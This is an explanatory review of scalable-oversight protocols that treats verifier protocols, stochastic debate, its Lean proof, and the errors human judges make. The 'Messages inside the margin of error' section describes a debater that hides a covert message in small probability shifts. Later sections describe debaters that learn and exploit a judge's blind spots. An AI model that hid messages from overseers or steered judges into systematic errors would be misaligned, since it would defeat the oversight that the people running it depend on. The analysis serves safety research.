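The time for rewinding excludes a single preliminary reading of the plan, which the verifier can reuse for later inputs.

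Because of the term εND, a more robust plan can require more computation from the verifier. With a million questions and ε = 0.1, the term is 100,000 times the depth. A plan that tolerates 10% of errors also tolerates 0.1%, so the verifier could reduce the term to 1,000 times the depth by running the protocol with ε = 0.001. However, this would raise 1/ε from 10 to 1,000, and an expert's time usually costs far more than a computer's.

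### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with an image classifier as the oracle, modelled on the judge in the first debate experiment. The plan shows the classifier many random six-pixel views of one handwritten digit and accepts a proposed answer if the classifier gives that answer for more than half of the views.

With 67 million views, the verifier queried the classifier about 80 times. It needed about an eighth of the time that running the plan directly would take, while the prover needed about 60 times as long. The researchers had selected images for which the plan was robust, so the experiment shows how much work the protocol takes but not how common robust tasks are.

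They also point out that the verifier could estimate a majority without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol is necessary only when a plan does more with the answers than count them, or uses them to choose later questions. It also helps with close votes. If the true share of yes votes is 49% and the prover claims a majority, over 1% of its list must be false, and 1,375 checks will miss every false entry only about once in a million times. The verifier would need more than 50,000 answers to be that reliable by sampling alone.

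### Which human judgements are robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the judge is human, because people make mistakes and a result that changes with a few of their answers doesn't mean very much. The argument is convincing for averages of many small ratings, such as the politeness of a chatbot or the readability of a textbook, but even these averages can fall close to the threshold. If the judge would find 7,990 of the 10,000 replies polite, a prover needs only 11 false verdicts to get the chatbot approved, and 132 random checks miss all of them about 86% of the time.

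Chen and colleagues' definition excludes such cases by requiring the plan to be robust on every input. Guan and colleagues require it only for the input in question, but the verifier can't tell in advance whether that condition holds. For a simple tally, the verifier can solve this by requiring the prover's list to show more than 90% polite replies. If at most 10% of the list is false, the true share is above 80%. But an honest prover can then no longer get approval for a chatbot that scores 85%.

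Other judgements are fragile because of their subject matter. One bad clause can ruin a client, and one flawed study reversed the result of the caffeine meta-analysis. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. This protects against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its lies on one judgement. Suppose five lawyers read each of 2,000 passages. To hide one dangerous passage that all five would reject, the prover has to falsify only three of the 10,000 answers. A verifier that checks a random half of the answers misses all three about one time in eight, even though it asks 5,000 questions, more than the 2,000 needed to have one lawyer read every passage. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn redundancy into a formal guarantee.

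The protocols also require an honest prover to be very accurate. A prover that predicts the judge correctly 95% of the time and reports its predictions honestly will pass 132 checks only about once in a thousand attempts, because the verifier rejects after a single mismatch. A verifier could allow some mismatches, but it would then need more questions to tell an honest prover with 5% errors from a dishonest one with over 10%.

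Chen and colleagues suggest future experiments to find out which realistic oversight tasks are robust. Researchers could collect all of a judge's answers for some small plans and find the fewest answers that must change to alter each result. Guan and colleagues did this for the classifier's votes, but they didn't test human judges.

### Judges who follow a polynomial

For fragile plans, Chen and colleagues instead assume that the oracle's answers agree with a low-degree polynomial, and that everyone can query this polynomial at any number, not just 0 and 1.

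The lawyer from the sum-check example approves a contract only if it has both an indemnity clause and a cap on liability, so her polynomial is ab. Suppose a plan asks her about a contract with only the indemnity clause, (1, 0), and another with only the cap, (0, 1), and outputs "yes" if she approves either. She approves neither. The protocol has four steps:

1. The prover draws a curve through the questions. Here G(t) = (1 − t, t), which gives (1, 0) at t = 0 and (0, 1) at t = 1. It also computes her answers along the curve, F(t) = (1 − t)t, and commits to both G and F.
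2. It proves that the plan asks the questions G(0) and G(1) and gives the claimed output when the answers are F(0) and F(1).
3. The verifier picks a random number u. The prover reveals G(u) and F(u), and proves that they match its commitments.
4. The verifier queries the oracle at G(u) and rejects the claim if the result differs from F(u).

A prover that claims the lawyer approves the second contract needs F(1) = 1, so it might commit to F(t) = t. If the verifier works modulo 97 and picks u = 10, then G(10) = (−9, 10) = (88, 10). The lawyer's polynomial gives −90, or 7, while the prover's F gives 10, so the verifier rejects the claim. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree on at most two of the 97 numbers.

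One false answer changes F almost everywhere, so a single query is enough even if the plan is fragile. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 40, F has degree at most 40 million. If the verifier picks from 2¹²⁸ numbers, the chance that a false F passes is about 1 in 10³¹.

The theorem's verifier runs in time proportional to the combined length of the input and a question, apart from a factor for security. The honest prover runs in time polynomial in the size of the plan. As with the hash commitment, the guarantee covers only cheating provers that run in polynomial time. It also depends on a standard assumption that certain lattice problems are hard.

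### Algebrisation

The "low-degree" assumption is mainly about access, rather than how regular the judge is. Chen and colleagues' formal definition encodes each question as one number and uses a polynomial in one variable. Read literally, this definition excludes every interesting yes-or-no judge. There are about a million 20-bit questions, so at least half a million have the same answer, and a non-constant polynomial in one variable needs a degree of at least half a million to take the same value that often.

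The paper's introduction avoids the problem by using one variable for each bit. Every judge then has a suitable polynomial whose degree is at most the length of the question, like the one with four weighted answers for the two clauses. The assumption now excludes no judge, but someone must be able to supply the polynomial's values at points such as (88, 10).

Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson studied this kind of access in 2009. A result algebrises if it holds for every oracle once the verifier can also query the oracle's extension, a low-degree polynomial that agrees with the oracle on strings of 0s and 1s. Guan and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE algebrises, as does the theorem that two separated provers can establish every claim in NEXP. In the sum-check example, a verifier with access to the extension can ask for the lawyer's value at (10, 7).

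Someone who holds all the entries of a database can calculate such values. Databases are Chen and colleagues' main example, and they include the web as a possible database. But each value may depend on every entry, so a verifier that can't read the whole database has to trust whoever does the calculation. A lawyer can judge only real contracts, so the obstacle from sum-check remains for her.

### Evidence for low degree in people

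The missing values would be easy to calculate if the judge were much simpler. Suppose a lawyer scores contracts by starting from 10 points and adding 30 for an indemnity clause and 20 for a cap. Her polynomial is 10 + 30a + 20b, where a and b are 1 if the contract has that term and 0 if it doesn't. Her scores on three actual contracts are therefore enough to determine the polynomial's value at (10, 7), which is 450.

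Researchers could test for this structure with ordinary contracts. If the judge's polynomial has degree 1, her score for a contract with both clauses must equal the sum of her scores for the two contracts with one clause each, minus her score for the contract with neither. If she gives 40 and 30 to the contracts with one clause and 10 to the contract with neither, she must give 60 to the contract with both. The lawyer who approves only contracts with both clauses fails this test, because she scores that contract 1 and the others 0. A polynomial of degree 2 allows interactions between two features but not among three, which researchers could check by having the judge score all eight combinations of three features.

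A good statistical fit wouldn't be enough for a fragile plan, because one departure from the polynomial could change the result. Adding the word "not" can reverse a clause, so the judge's answers are unlikely to be a low-degree polynomial in the raw text, and someone would have to decide which features each contract has. If the test succeeded, the oracle might become unnecessary. With 40 yes-or-no features and only pairwise interactions, 821 well-chosen answers determine the whole polynomial, and anyone could then calculate the judge's other answers.

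Chen and colleagues offer no evidence that human answers have low degree. They describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. That is a more plausible description of a person, but their theorem doesn't yet cover such oracles.

### Signed answers

A judge can also add structure to her answers deliberately. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* considers an oracle that attaches a digital signature to each answer. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. The prover shows that it has a signed answer to every question in the plan, so the verifier needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust plan. The verifier must still trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to protect the key.

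This suits answers that already exist, such as test results that a laboratory signed when it produced them. It would not save the expert in the caffeine study any work, because she would still have to give and sign all 200 verdicts.

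## Judges whose answers vary at random

The protocols that need at most one question to a person assume fixed answers, but lawyers disagree with each other, and the same lawyer sometimes answers the same question differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore give a protocol for a stochastic oracle, whose answers vary at random. They consider this version necessary for most real uses. This protocol needs far more human answers, and the number depends on how much the plan magnifies small errors about what people would say.

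### Disputes about probabilities

A stochastic oracle has a fixed probability of answering yes to each question, and it draws a new yes or no on every query, independently of all other answers. One way to build such an oracle is to send each query to a rater drawn at random from a large pool. If three quarters of the pool see a clear flaw in study 57, each query asking whether that study has a clear flaw returns yes with probability ¾.

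The plan's output, M^O(x), now varies too. The correct answer is "yes" if M^O(x) = 1 with probability above ⅔, and "no" if the probability is below ⅓. An input whose probability falls in between has no correct answer, and the theory leaves out tasks with such inputs. For example, if 50.2% of raters approve of a contract, a plan that takes the majority view of 1,001 raters approves it about 55% of the time, which is between the two thresholds.

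When a rater's answers vary at random, debater B can no longer win by pointing to a false verdict, because the rater could have given either verdict. Debater A could write a transcript in which each answer is one the rater might have given, but all the close calls favor A. The debaters therefore have to argue about probabilities, and a small lie about these can be enough to change the outcome.

Suppose a plan approves a contract only if raters find all 1,000 of its passages safe, and each passage has a 99.8% chance of being rated safe. The plan approves the contract with probability 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%, so the correct answer is "no". If A claims that every chance is 100%, the claims imply that approval is certain. Each claim is wrong by only 0.2 percentage points, so to refute one, the verifier would need to ask about 500 raters before it could expect even one to object.

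### K-Lipschitz plans

Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this effect with a condition on the plan. M is K-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K × (the largest difference between P[O(z) = 1] and P[O′(z) = 1] for any question z)

K therefore limits how much the plan can magnify an error about the judge. For a plan with T steps, K is at most about T, because each query can add at most one such error. Mechanical steps add nothing, so K is at most about 200 for the caffeine study with 200 queries.

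The value of K depends on how the answers are used. Suppose the plan is to ask the judge one of 1,001 questions, chosen at random, and output the answer. The chance of outputting 1 is then the average of the judge's 1,001 probabilities of answering 1. Shifting each probability by one percentage point shifts the average by at most one point, so K is about 1.

If the plan needs 1,001 yeses and every rater would say yes, lowering each probability of a yes by a tiny amount δ lowers the chance of success by about 1,001δ, so K is about 1,001. But K also depends on the oracle. If raters are evenly split on every question, the same plan almost never succeeds, and small shifts in the probabilities make almost no difference. The chance of success changes most, relative to the size of the shift, when every probability rises from ½ to 1. That raises the chance of success from nearly 0 to 1, so K is about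 2. Whenever the correct answer is "yes", though, a plan that needs unanimity has a K of at least about ⅔ of T.

A majority of T answers falls between these extremes. When opinion is evenly split, K is about √(2T/π), or 0.8√T, which is 25 for 1,001 answers. An exactly even split has no correct answer, but a split with 50.7% in favour does, and K is almost the same. If 90% of raters would say yes to every question, tiny shifts have almost no effect, and only a shift of more than 40 points reverses the majority. K is then about 2.3, and it approaches 2.5 as T grows.

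Redundancy can therefore lower K. Suppose the plan for the 1,000-passage contract asks 15 raters about each passage and takes the majority view. If 95% of raters find each passage safe, K is about 7, even though every passage must still pass.

A small K does not guarantee the robustness that single-prover protocols need. A plan that asks one question and outputs the answer has a K of about 1, but a single false answer reverses its output.

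### The protocol

The debaters build a transcript of the plan one bit at a time. They use a number d, which is 150K rounded up, to set how precise their claims must be. Each round has the following steps:

1. A states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier entries it depends on.
2. The debaters toss a coin together. A copy of A and a copy of B each name a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The next bit is 1 if the result is no larger than A's stated probability, and 0 otherwise.
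3. B may abort the debate if it believes that A has broken the rules.

If B aborts at a query, the verifier puts the question to 192d² log 100 raters. B wins if the share who say yes differs from A's probability by at least 1/(4d), and otherwise A wins. If B aborts at a mechanical step, the verifier carries out that step itself. If B never aborts, the last bit of the transcript decides the debate, and the verifier consults no raters.

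The joint coin toss stops A from stating honest probabilities and then choosing the outcomes. Suppose A gives ¾ as the probability that the bit is 1, and the two copies name 0.62 and 0.71. The sum is 1.33, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.33. This is below ¾, so the bit is 1. If either number is uniformly random and independent of the other, every result between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so a dishonest debater can't influence the toss alone.

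In the caffeine study, A might claim that a rater has a ¾ chance of finding a clear flaw in study 57. With K = 1, d is 150. An honest B aborts if its own estimate differs from A's by at least 1/300. If B aborts, the verifier rejects A's claim unless between about 74.8% and 75.2% of the raters find a clear flaw.

Honest debaters can't know the probabilities exactly, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors. The proof treats their estimates as a slightly different oracle, in which every probability is within 1/d of the true one. Because the plan is K-Lipschitz, using this oracle changes the plan's chance of outputting 1 by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. The rest of the proof accounts for unlucky samples.

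### What Theorem 6.2 guarantees

For a K-Lipschitz plan with T steps and questions of l bits, Theorem 6.2 gives these costs:

- Each honest debater needs time O(K²T log T).
- The verifier needs time O(K² + l log T).
- Human raters answer O(K²) questions.

Completeness is 3/5 and soundness is 2/5, so an honest debater may lose two debates in five. Training then has to work with a reward that is wrong that often. The same bounds apply when A also has to propose the plan, as long as A already has an acceptable one.

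Running the plan directly takes at most T human answers, so the protocol can save human work only if K² is well below T. For an evenly split majority, K² is about 0.64T, and the saving disappears. For a plan that needs T yeses from raters who all agree, K² is about T², far more than T.

Someone also has to choose K before the debate, although K depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. If the guess is too low, false claims can win. In the contract with 1,000 passages, A's false claims were each wrong by 0.2 percentage points. If the parties had assumed K = 1, B would have objected only to errors of about 0.33 points or more, and A would have won. A cautious designer of a majority plan would have to set K to 0.8√T, even if opinion later turned out to be lopsided.

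### Twenty million answers

The number of human answers the verifier needs doesn't grow with T, but it is very large. With K = 1, it is 192 × 150² × log 100. The logarithm must be natural for the proof to give its stated bounds, so the total is 19.9 million answers. At one minute per answer, settling one objection would take about 166 years of full-time work.

The table applies the published formula to the earlier examples, each with 1,001 possible questions.

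| Plan | Raters' opinions | K | Answers if B objects | Answers to run the plan once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one question at random | Any | 1 | 20 million | 1 |
| Take the majority | 90% yes on every question | 2.3 | 103 million | 1,001 |
| Take the majority | Evenly split | 25 | 13 billion | 1,001 |
| Require every answer to be yes | All raters say yes | 1,001 | 20 trillion | 1,001 |

None of these debates saves human work. The contract plan with 15 raters per passage needs 15,000 answers when run directly and over 900 million in a disputed debate. For a majority with 90% in favour, the protocol saves work only when the plan has more than about 120 million questions, and a small random sample of raters would settle that case anyway.

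The debaters face a similar burden, since an honest debater simulates about 50 million answers to estimate one probability when K = 1 and T = 1,000. A language model could state the probability directly, but the proof requires it to be within 1/1,200 of the truth. An honest A whose estimate was off by one percentage point would almost certainly lose if B objected.

The number of answers is this large largely because the proof uses generous margins. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, gives the verifier the same reliability with 32d² log 100 answers, or 3.3 million. Setting d to 20K instead of 150K reduces the number to about 59,000, and the same argument still gives completeness of 0.59 and soundness of 0.44. A verifier could also stop early when a lie is obvious. If A says 75% and the truth is 25%, a few dozen answers are enough. But halving the permitted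 error always takes about four times as many answers, so the number still grows as K².

The theorem's "constant" therefore means only that the number of answers stays the same as the plan gets longer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in their 2026 paper on query complexity that previous work had not analysed the practical cost of human oversight.

### The machine-checked proof

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They warn that the constants in the Lean version differ from those in the paper, and advise readers to trust the Lean version when in doubt. The figure of 20 million therefore applies to the protocol as printed in the paper and is not a minimum for the method.

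The formal proof covers correctness but not memory use, and counts only oracle queries as running time, according to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's entry in Reservoir, a registry of Lean packages. The proof also assumes a slightly weaker Lipschitz condition, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

The coin toss is also different in the code shown in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023), where it is a fixed part of the protocol that the debaters cannot influence. The computer has therefore checked the argument about probabilities and objections, but not the method of adding two numbers from separate copies.

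The Lean version gives soundness as 3/5, while the paper gives it as 2/5. When another mathematician asked about the difference, Irving explained that both figures in the Lean version are probabilities of success. A verifier that rejects false claims at least 3/5 of the time accepts them at most 2/5 of the time, so the two versions agree.

### Messages inside the margin of error

The tolerance that protects honest debaters also lets a debater pursue a second goal. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a debater that tries both to win and to convey something outside the debate's topic. In the paper's example, a debater arguing about whether a bridge is unsafe also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

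In their model, the hidden message Q is +1 or −1. A estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small shift Δ if Q is +1 or subtracts it if Q is −1. The coin tosses use A's stated probabilities, so the whole transcript contains slightly more yeses for one message than for the other. Holland and colleagues measure how much the verifier's view of the debate reveals about Q, whether or not anyone notices.

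They prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest B will almost certainly not win by objecting. A's chance of winning stays within 1.4 percentage points of the plan's own chance of outputting 1. Much larger shifts make B object, and A usually loses. The information about Q grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a fixed share of the total. Their discussion gives ΔT, but the theorem and its proof give Δ²T.

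The square makes a large difference. With K = 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Over 5.76 million steps, with yes and no nearly equally likely at each, the two messages differ by about 4,800 yeses, while chance typically moves the total by about 1,200. A reader who knew the unshifted probabilities could identify the message about 98% of the time. Over 2,400 steps, where ΔT is already 1, the messages differ by two yeses, while chance typically moves the total by about 24.

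A plan with a few thousand human judgements would therefore reveal very little in this way. The theorem also assumes that every step has a probability between 1% and 99%, whereas most steps in a real plan are mechanical. However, the limit of 1/2,400 is conservative, because B objects only to differences of about 1/300. A shift of 1/500 would usually pass too, and the message would then need about 250,000 steps.

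An objection can reveal the message at once, because the verifier then sees the number that A stated. Holland and colleagues show that the exact fraction reveals Q for most values of Δ. Rounding the stated probabilities might prevent this, and they mention changing the precision as one possible remedy, but they don't analyse it.

The remedy that Holland and colleagues analyse lets B object to a persistent drift over the last W rounds, even if no single probability is far enough off to justify an objection. The verifier then samples raters' answers for all W rounds and compares the total with A's claims. Catching a shift of 1/2,400 when K = 1 requires W = 256, and by their formula the verifier then needs about 11 billion answers. They acknowledge that the check makes more work for the verifier, but with human raters that much work would make it infeasible.

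Their broader point, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that a debater can still choose among correct answers when every answer must be correct. In another of their examples, an algorithm searches a list in which three quarters of the marked entries are in one half. It samples at random and stops at the first marked entry it finds. The answer is always correct, but three times out of four it also reveals which half has more of them.

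### What independence assumes about raters

Theorem 6.2 requires every answer to be independent, and Holland and colleagues state that this includes repeated answers to the same question. Asking one lawyer the same question a thousand times doesn't satisfy the assumption, because she will remember what she said. The verifier needs a new rater each time, and the raters must not confer.

No company has 20 million lawyers. Suppose a company has 500, each of whom always gives the same answer to the same question. If the judge is defined as these 500 lawyers, asking each of them once gives the exact share who say yes, and the rest of the 20 million answers are unnecessary. If the 500 are meant to represent all lawyers, the share who say yes will typically differ from the share among all lawyers by about two percentage points. This error is over ten times the verifier's tolerance of 1/600, and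 asking the same lawyers again doesn't reduce it.

The answers to different questions must also be independent. Suppose a contract has ten borderline passages, and half of all lawyers object to every one while the other half accept them all. If each passage goes to its own randomly chosen lawyer, the chance that all ten pass is 1 in 1,024. If one randomly chosen lawyer reads the whole contract, the chance is 1 in 2. The oracle model gives the first figure, so its "correct" answer is that the contract fails, although half of all lawyers would approve it.

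The plan can avoid this if someone can describe the difference between the lawyers. A coin toss at the start can choose between strict and lenient, and the question for every passage is then what a lawyer of that kind would say. This doesn't work for differences that nobody has noticed.

The 2025 protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* has a similar problem. It requires arguments to be stable, meaning roughly that they don't depend on tiny changes in estimated probabilities. The protocol needs this condition to be useful but not to be safe, whereas in the 2023 protocol a dishonest A can win if K is larger than the parties assumed. One way to make an argument stable is to take a majority over independent pieces of evidence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post that no specialist had checked, notes that the protocol's designers concede that queries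 to the oracles cannot verify this independence. Raters who share a blind spot cause the same difficulty, because collecting more of their answers only measures their common error more precisely.

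## Judges who are wrong in systematic ways

Suppose study 57 in the caffeine example gave each student caffeine in one term and a placebo in another. The design is sound because each student serves as their own comparison, but three quarters of raters think the study lacks a control group and call this a clear flaw. If debater A correctly states that a rater has a three-quarters chance of calling this a clear flaw, an objection from debater B will almost certainly fail, and the plan will probably discard study 57. If study 57 is the one that found a gain of three exam points, discarding it reverses the result of the meta-analysis.

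A debate can reach a wrong answer even when both debaters follow the rules perfectly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that proofs about debate define the correct answer by the judge's verdicts, so a debate that establishes what the judge would conclude counts as correct even if the judge is mistaken.

### Asking again

If lawyers err independently and each has a 40% chance of getting a question wrong, a majority vote of 101 lawyers is wrong about 2% of the time. If each has a 60% chance of getting it wrong, the vote is wrong about 98% of the time.

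The errors of language models that stand in for human judges are also far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between errors in single-model panels, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. On one benchmark, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for panels of Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for panels of MiniMax models. By the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), nine votes with a correlation ρ of 0.95 are worth about 1.05 independent votes. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent errors would predict.

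In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked, but did not answer, whether their results extend to "settings where O gives incorrect answers on some subset of queries". They suggested studying errors on either a randomly selected subset or an arbitrary subset of limited size.

Random errors are much easier to handle than errors on an arbitrary subset of questions. If a judge answers a random 5% of questions wrongly, a plan can include three wordings of each question and use the majority answer, which will be wrong about 0.7% of the time. If the 5% is arbitrary, it may contain all three wordings of the same question, and the majority answer will then be wrong. A rater who misunderstands the design of study 57 will probably misunderstand it in every wording, so the arbitrary version is closer to how people make mistakes.

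### A limit on the judge's errors

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a way to handle the arbitrary version. He models the judge as a stochastic oracle, a function from questions to probability distributions over answers. He starts from a plan that would be safe if the judge made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones, but is unsafe with real people. He aims to find an assumption about people that is plausible in advance, testable by experiment, and strong enough to support a proof.

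Irving's candidate assumption is that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. For example, if μ makes ten questions equally likely and ε is 0.1, the judge may be wrong about one of the ten. Irving doesn't define when a probabilistic answer counts as wrong, but a natural reading is that it does when the judge's most likely answer is false. He leaves errors in known places to other methods. For instance, a researcher who knew that raters misjudge studies like number 57 could write the plan so that only a statistician assesses them.

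The assumption requires a truth that is separate from the judge's answers. The earlier model had no such truth, so replacing a lenient lawyer with a strict one changed the correct answers.

### Letting one debater overwrite answers

In Irving's protocol, A argues that a claim is true and B tries to refute it. B chooses a rule R that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions, measured by μ. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, B may replace the judge's answer with any answer.

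Suppose a buyer has paid a deposit for a machine, and A claims that she will get the deposit back if the supplier goes bankrupt, through either a bank guarantee or an insurance policy. The guarantee works only if the true answers to questions 1 to 5 are all yes, and the insurance works only if the same holds for questions 6 to 10. One question might be whether the guarantee outlasts the supplier's bankruptcy. In the debate, A picks the guarantee or the insurance, B picks one of the five questions about A's choice, and a lawyer answers it. The ten questions are equally likely and ε is 0.1, so B may mark one question, but must do so before A picks.

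| True answers | Lawyer's answers | Ordinary debate | Debate with one rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to all ten | Yes to all ten | A wins, correctly | B spoils one argument, but A wins with the other, correctly |
| No to 3 and 8 | No to 8 only | A wins with the guarantee, wrongly | B changes 3 to no and A loses, correctly |
| Yes to all ten | No to 8 only | A wins with the guarantee, correctly | B changes 3 to no and A loses, wrongly |
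| No to 3 and 8 | Yes to all ten | A wins, wrongly | B can change only one answer, so A wins, wrongly |

The lawyer gives the same ten answers in the second and third rows, so a protocol that relies only on her answers can't distinguish the false claim from the true one. The rewriting rule rejects both. In the last row she makes two mistakes, more than the assumption allows, so the protection fails.

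If the claim is false and the judge's errors stay within the limit, B can mark exactly the questions that the judge gets wrong and restore the true answers. The plan then gives the same result as with a perfect judge, and A loses. If the claim is true, B can use its rewrites to spoil correct answers, so A wins only if the claim survives every set of rewrites that the rule permits. A therefore needs spare arguments. In the first row, the guarantee and the insurance together survive a rewrite, though neither would alone.

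Many plans in oversight depend on every one of their arguments. A contract of 2,000 passages is safe only if every passage is safe, so B can defeat the claim that it is safe by rewriting one verdict. If the contract contains one dangerous passage and A argues that the contract is dangerous, B can defeat that claim too by rewriting the verdict on that passage. Neither claim can win, so the debate gives no usable answer. The single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues also fail on fragile plans, but there the wrong answers come from a lying prover, while here the judge may really believe them.

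### Ordinary questions and questions that debaters choose

The protocol depends heavily on the choice of the distribution μ, and Irving calls his own first statement of the protocol misleading because it leaves μ unspecified. He distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution of questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well.

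A judge's error rate in a debate can be very different from her error rate on ordinary work. Suppose a lawyer misreads every clause that contains three negations and makes no other mistakes. If such clauses make up 0.5% of her ordinary work, her error rate there is 0.5%. But a debater that has learned about this weakness can phrase every doubtful clause with three negations, and she will then be wrong about nearly every question she is asked in the debate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar effect in research by AI agents, in which optimisation pressure concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

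A low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore not enough to make an ordinary debate safe. The rewriting rule can still stop false claims, as long as the rule and the assumption use the same distribution. If ε is 0.5% of the lawyer's ordinary questions, B can mark every clause with three negations, but B can also use the same 0.5% to mark anything else.

Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, showed how damaging this could be. He replaced the human with a halting oracle, which reports whether any given computer program eventually stops. Suppose the debate is about whether one program, T, stops, and μ makes all programs equally likely. Only a tiny fraction of programs have any bearing on T, so B can rewrite the oracle's answers about all of them. A then loses unless it can prove its claim without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was. He also asked whether B chooses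 its rule after seeing the question, which it does in the version of the protocol that Irving describes in most detail. Irving's reply dealt only with how to choose ε.

The objection applies to contracts as well. Suppose μ covers ten million questions that lawyers answer in a year, and ε is 0.1%. B may then mark 10,000 of them, more than enough to cover all 2,000 passages of the contract in dispute, so A can't win any claim that depends on the lawyer's opinion. If μ covers only the questions about this contract, B may rewrite only two verdicts, and a well-supported claim can survive. But this assumes that the lawyer misjudges at most two passages in a document that an AI system may have written to exploit her weaknesses. A broad distribution makes the assumption easier to believe but the protocol nearly useless, and Irving's post doesn't resolve this tradeoff.

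The induced distribution has one practical advantage: researchers can always observe it by running the trained debaters, while they may not know the natural distribution. But giving B the power to rewrite answers also changes which questions A has an incentive to raise, so researchers would have to measure the induced distribution again after training with the new rule.

### A frozen copy instead of a list

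B can't write its rule down. For questions of 24,000 bits, a complete list of which ones it marks would need 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ entries. Irving borrows an idea from cross-examination and stores the rule in a copy of B, which he calls Cliff:

1. The debaters receive the question in dispute.
2. The verifier saves a snapshot of B. This is Cliff, who can say whether he would mark any given question.
3. The verifier draws sample questions from μ and asks Cliff about each, to check that he doesn't mark too many.
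4. A and B debate as usual, but B sets the answer to any question that Cliff marks.

As in the rewinding method, the verifier restores Cliff from the snapshot before each request. A and B continue from the moment of the snapshot and can predict what he will mark. Step 3 needs no human work. In a sample of 10,000 questions, a rule that marks 1% of them will typically mark 100, give or take 10.

The weakness is that Cliff must work out his rule before the debate begins, when nobody knows which questions will come up. Irving considered building the rule gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but couldn't see how. The same question may come up in different branches, so B can't simply give each branch its own share of the allowance. For example, whether English law governs the sale could matter to both the guarantee and the insurance.

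The proof that A wins only with a robust argument also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Realistic debaters can use only rules they can describe efficiently. "Clauses with three negations" is such a rule, but a set of mistakes with nothing in common may not fit any such rule. Irving tentatively expected some guarantee to hold under this restriction.

### Choosing ε without an answer key

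Dai also asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment, since many of the questions relevant to oversight have no known answers to compare with the judge's. Irving gave two replies.

The first was to put more effort into some of the answers. Suppose researchers draw 1,000 questions from μ and give them to a team of specialists with plenty of time. If the specialists disagree with the ordinary judge on 30 questions and are right each time, the judge's error rate is at least about 3%. The comparison can't detect mistakes that the specialists share, and it requires researchers to know μ, which Irving conceded is hard.

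His second reply was to choose ε based on competitiveness rather than safety. Developers would raise ε until the debates stopped making progress on the task they cared about, and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε at which the debates still make progress, but the judge's error rate could be higher than that.

Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought a single fraction was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired or rushed. Those mistakes are mostly scattered, but manipulation can cause many mistakes in the same direction. An error rate measured with rested, unhurried judges might not hold in a real debate.

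The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the same problem as central in its sketch of the argument developers would need to show that a system trained by debate is safe. It expects random errors to cancel out over training and worries only about systematic ones. The argument has to show that people's systematic error is limited. Because a model will simulate the judge during training, the argument also has to show that the simulation adds little error.

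For the first of these claims, UK AISI suggests trial debates and comparisons with known answers in fields such as mathematics. It notes that the results might not carry over to other fields, and that nobody knows how low the error would need to be. It restricts the sketch to AI research questions and leaves out value judgements, partly because it expects less systematic bias in research questions. Even so, it expects good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument.

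### Judges who know what the AI system thinks

Some measurements of human error now exist, though not for the full protocols. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. They asked 106 English-speaking freelancers in Britain 48 two-choice questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

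For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and revised their estimates again. Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions for how to check its answer. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%).

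After their research, participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. The research had some value, because participants moved towards GPT-4's answer less strongly when it was wrong. But even on those questions, they were more confident in its answer after looking for evidence than before.

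The participants' written explanations suggest why. Many treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation, and one who couldn't settle a legal question leaned towards GPT-4's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of those suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

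With an error rate of 26%, few arguments would still hold under the rewriting rule. If a plan took a simple majority over many equally likely questions, A would need to win more than 76% of the verdicts. However, the questions were hard for people without training, and a debate would divide them into smaller ones. Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply to the simple methods they tested and reveal little about scalable oversight in general.

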